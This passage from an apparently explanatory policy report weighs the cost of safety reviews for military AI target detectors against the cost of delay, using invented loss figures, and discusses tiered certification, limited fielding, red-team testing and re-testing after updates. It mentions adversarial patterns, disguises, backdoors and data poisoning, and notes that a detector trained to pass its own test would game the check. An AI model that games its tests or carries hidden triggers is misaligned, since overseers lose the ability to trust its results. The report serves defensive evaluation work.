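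In the old Maven tests, the software scored 60 percent and analysts scored 84 percent. Suppose, generously, that both figures are recall and that analysts have time to watch only a tenth of the video, while the software processes all of it. If 100 launchers were spread evenly through the video, analysts alone would find about eight and the software would find 60. Even if a disguise halved the software's recall, it would still find 30, although someone would have to sort them from the false alarms.

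The best answer is that any comparison of detectors with human analysts has to account for an enemy who is trying to fool them. Danks observes that people are largely unaffected by patterns computed to fool AI, so a detector that equals an analyst on ordinary video could do far worse than the analyst when an enemy uses an effective pattern. People do fall for other tricks, such as wooden rocket launchers. A fair comparison therefore has to test both on the same disguised targets with the same time limit, and that test would itself be a safety review.

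Comparison with the alternative favors the detector most when it flags footage nobody would otherwise watch, and much less when it guides a weapon, because the alternative then may be to hold fire.

### When a review pays for itself

An invented example puts the cost of delay and the cost of failure in the same units. Suppose a new detector would prevent two losses a week by finding launchers sooner. An eight-week review then costs 16 losses. Suppose also that a serious flaw would cost 200 losses before the force dealt with it, and that the review finds half of all such flaws. If *p* is the chance that the detector has a serious flaw, the review saves on average

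*p* × 0.5 × 200 = 100*p*

losses. It pays when 100*p* exceeds 16, so when the chance of a flaw is above 16 percent. At 10 percent, the review would save 10 losses and cost 16. At 30 percent, it would save 30 for the same cost.

The answer depends heavily on how the review is designed. The last two rows of the table assume that the force makes limited use of the detector during an eight-week review and gets half the usual benefit, one prevented loss a week. The two rows differ in how much of a flaw's damage could happen during those weeks.

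| Review | Losses from delay | Average losses saved if there is a flaw | Pays when the chance of a flaw exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, finds half of flaws | 16 | 100 | 16% |
| Two weeks, finds half | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Two weeks, finds a fifth | 4 | 40 | 10% |
| Eight weeks with limited use, a tenth of the damage possible | 8 | 90 | 9% |
| Eight weeks with limited use, half of the damage possible | 8 | 50 | 16% |

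A two-week review is better than an eight-week one if it finds as many flaws, but it will usually find fewer. If it finds only a fifth as many, it is still the better choice when the chance of a flaw is below 20 percent. Above that, the eight-week review is better, despite the 12 extra losses from the additional six weeks.

Limited use is worthwhile only if the restrictions reduce the danger more than the benefit. In the last row they halve both, so limited use is never the best choice. The force would do better to field the detector at once below 16 percent and to wait for the full review above it.

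Nobody has published a reliable figure for *p*, and the result depends heavily on how many losses a flaw would cause. If a flaw would cause 50 losses instead of 200, the eight-week review reduces total losses only when *p* is above 64 percent. If it would cause 1,000, the threshold is about 3 percent. A three-to-six-month security authorisation would result in 26 to 52 losses at the same rate, which is hard to justify unless serious security flaws are common.

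The example also counts every loss equally, although different people may suffer them. The losses from delay fall mostly on a force's own soldiers, while a false alarm may kill civilians on the other side of the front, so a force that counts only its own losses will review too little.

Maven's detectors did badly in one new region after another, so the chance of a serious weakness in an unfamiliar region is probably well above 16 percent. The chance should be far lower after a small update in a familiar region.

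### Reviews scaled to the consequences

Courtney proposes three levels of review. Low-risk office software would go through automated checks in 72 hours. Mission-support tools, including aids for intelligence analysis, would get a 15-day review. Autonomous weapons and targeting software would need the full assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use.

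The launcher detector would probably fall in the middle level when it flags images and the top level when it ranks targets or guides a drone. A 15-day review would lead to about four losses in the example, so the middle level seems acceptable. But Courtney's 15-day figure is for a model that one service has already certified and another wants to adopt, so the first certification could take much longer.

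The levels also depend on keeping each use separate. According to Shabibi, a detection that only pointed out a vehicle at Barisha led to an attack. If staff send a detector's output straight into a target list, the detector belongs in the top level regardless of its official label.

Courtney acknowledges that a new certification board could itself become a bottleneck. He suggests returning its powers to the individual services if it misses its deadlines in its first 18 months. He does not estimate the scheme's cost, and its main requirement, experienced testers, is scarce. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

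The Pentagon does not always follow its existing AI guidelines. GAO surveyed 10 Pentagon bodies about one AI project each, including projects for target recognition and counter-camouflage (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that four of the 10 said their project had no requirements matching the department's responsible-AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output. These 10 chosen cases, out of the 378 that the department has counted, cannot show how common these gaps are.

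### Limited fielding

Limited fielding suits surveillance especially well. A force can run a new detector in the background on video that analysts are already watching, then compare its results with theirs. Nobody acts on the detector's output, so its mistakes harm no one, and the analysts' results provide the human baseline that Maven lacked. The comparison will not reveal launchers that both the analysts and the detector missed, so testers should also drive some disguised vehicles of their own through the area.

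Armed drones need stronger restrictions. A force could let the detector follow only targets that an operator has chosen, or use it only over ground its own troops hold, where the enemy is less likely to recover a crashed drone. Both restrictions probably reduce the danger more than they reduce the benefit. Halving the number of drones flown over enemy territory does not, because the enemy needs only one wreck to copy the model.

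Limited use also tends to expand. If a trial unit finds two launchers in the first week, its commander will soon want the detector everywhere. The force should therefore set the conditions for wider use before the trial begins, when nobody can yet cite a success as a reason to expand.

### Continuous red-team testing

Courtney wants the testing of every AI model to include a compulsory red-team stage covering poisoned data, evasion, theft and the origin of pre-trained parts. Requiring this stage before fielding adds delay, but a red team can keep attacking the detector after it enters service without adding any, although the force still has to pay for the team.

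In the invented example, suppose such a team also finds half of all serious flaws, but on average after a flaw has done a quarter of its damage. It prevents 75*p* losses with no delay. The eight-week review prevents 100*p* losses but causes 16 through delay, so it is better only when the chance of a flaw is above 64 percent.

Continuous testing is better suited to flaws that cause steady damage, such as poor recall on netted vehicles. It works less well against a backdoor, because an enemy could hold back the trigger and do all the damage in one large attack. Checks on training data and public models should therefore come before fielding. The red team also needs realistic tasks. Otherwise, it could easily spend months computing patterns to fool the detector when a crew with a tarpaulin would have done so in an afternoon. SABER helps to discourage this by scoring its attackers partly on cost.

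### Re-testing after updates

Courtney recommends automatic monitoring for falling performance, quarterly reviews of the Pentagon's main AI projects and annual updates to every fielded system's assurance case. Quarterly reviews may suit an office tool, but an enemy that repaints its trucks every 30 days could change their pattern three times between reviews. It is better to review a system after an update or a drop in performance than on a fixed schedule.

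Most updates need only a short test. In the example, a one-day automated test causes about 0.3 losses. Even if it found only a tenth of serious flaws, it would prevent more losses than it caused whenever the chance that an update had introduced a serious flaw was above about 1.4 percent. The test should check that the new version can find everything the old one could, including targets in snow, in forests and under known disguises. Testers have to keep the test images away from the developer and replace them often, or the developer will train the detector to pass the test.

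Someone also has to decide which updates are major enough for a full review. The developer's own description of an update is a poor guide, because a small change to the training images can have large effects. A force could instead run the old and new versions on the same recorded video and send the new one for a full review if their detections differed by more than a set amount.

Long reviews can also start earlier. GAO has recommended that testers help plan programmes from the beginning and test in repeated rounds, with continuing feedback from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. Testers who join at the start can film disguised vehicles while the developer is still training the model. More of an eight-week review would then be complete before the detector was finished, so the review would delay it less.
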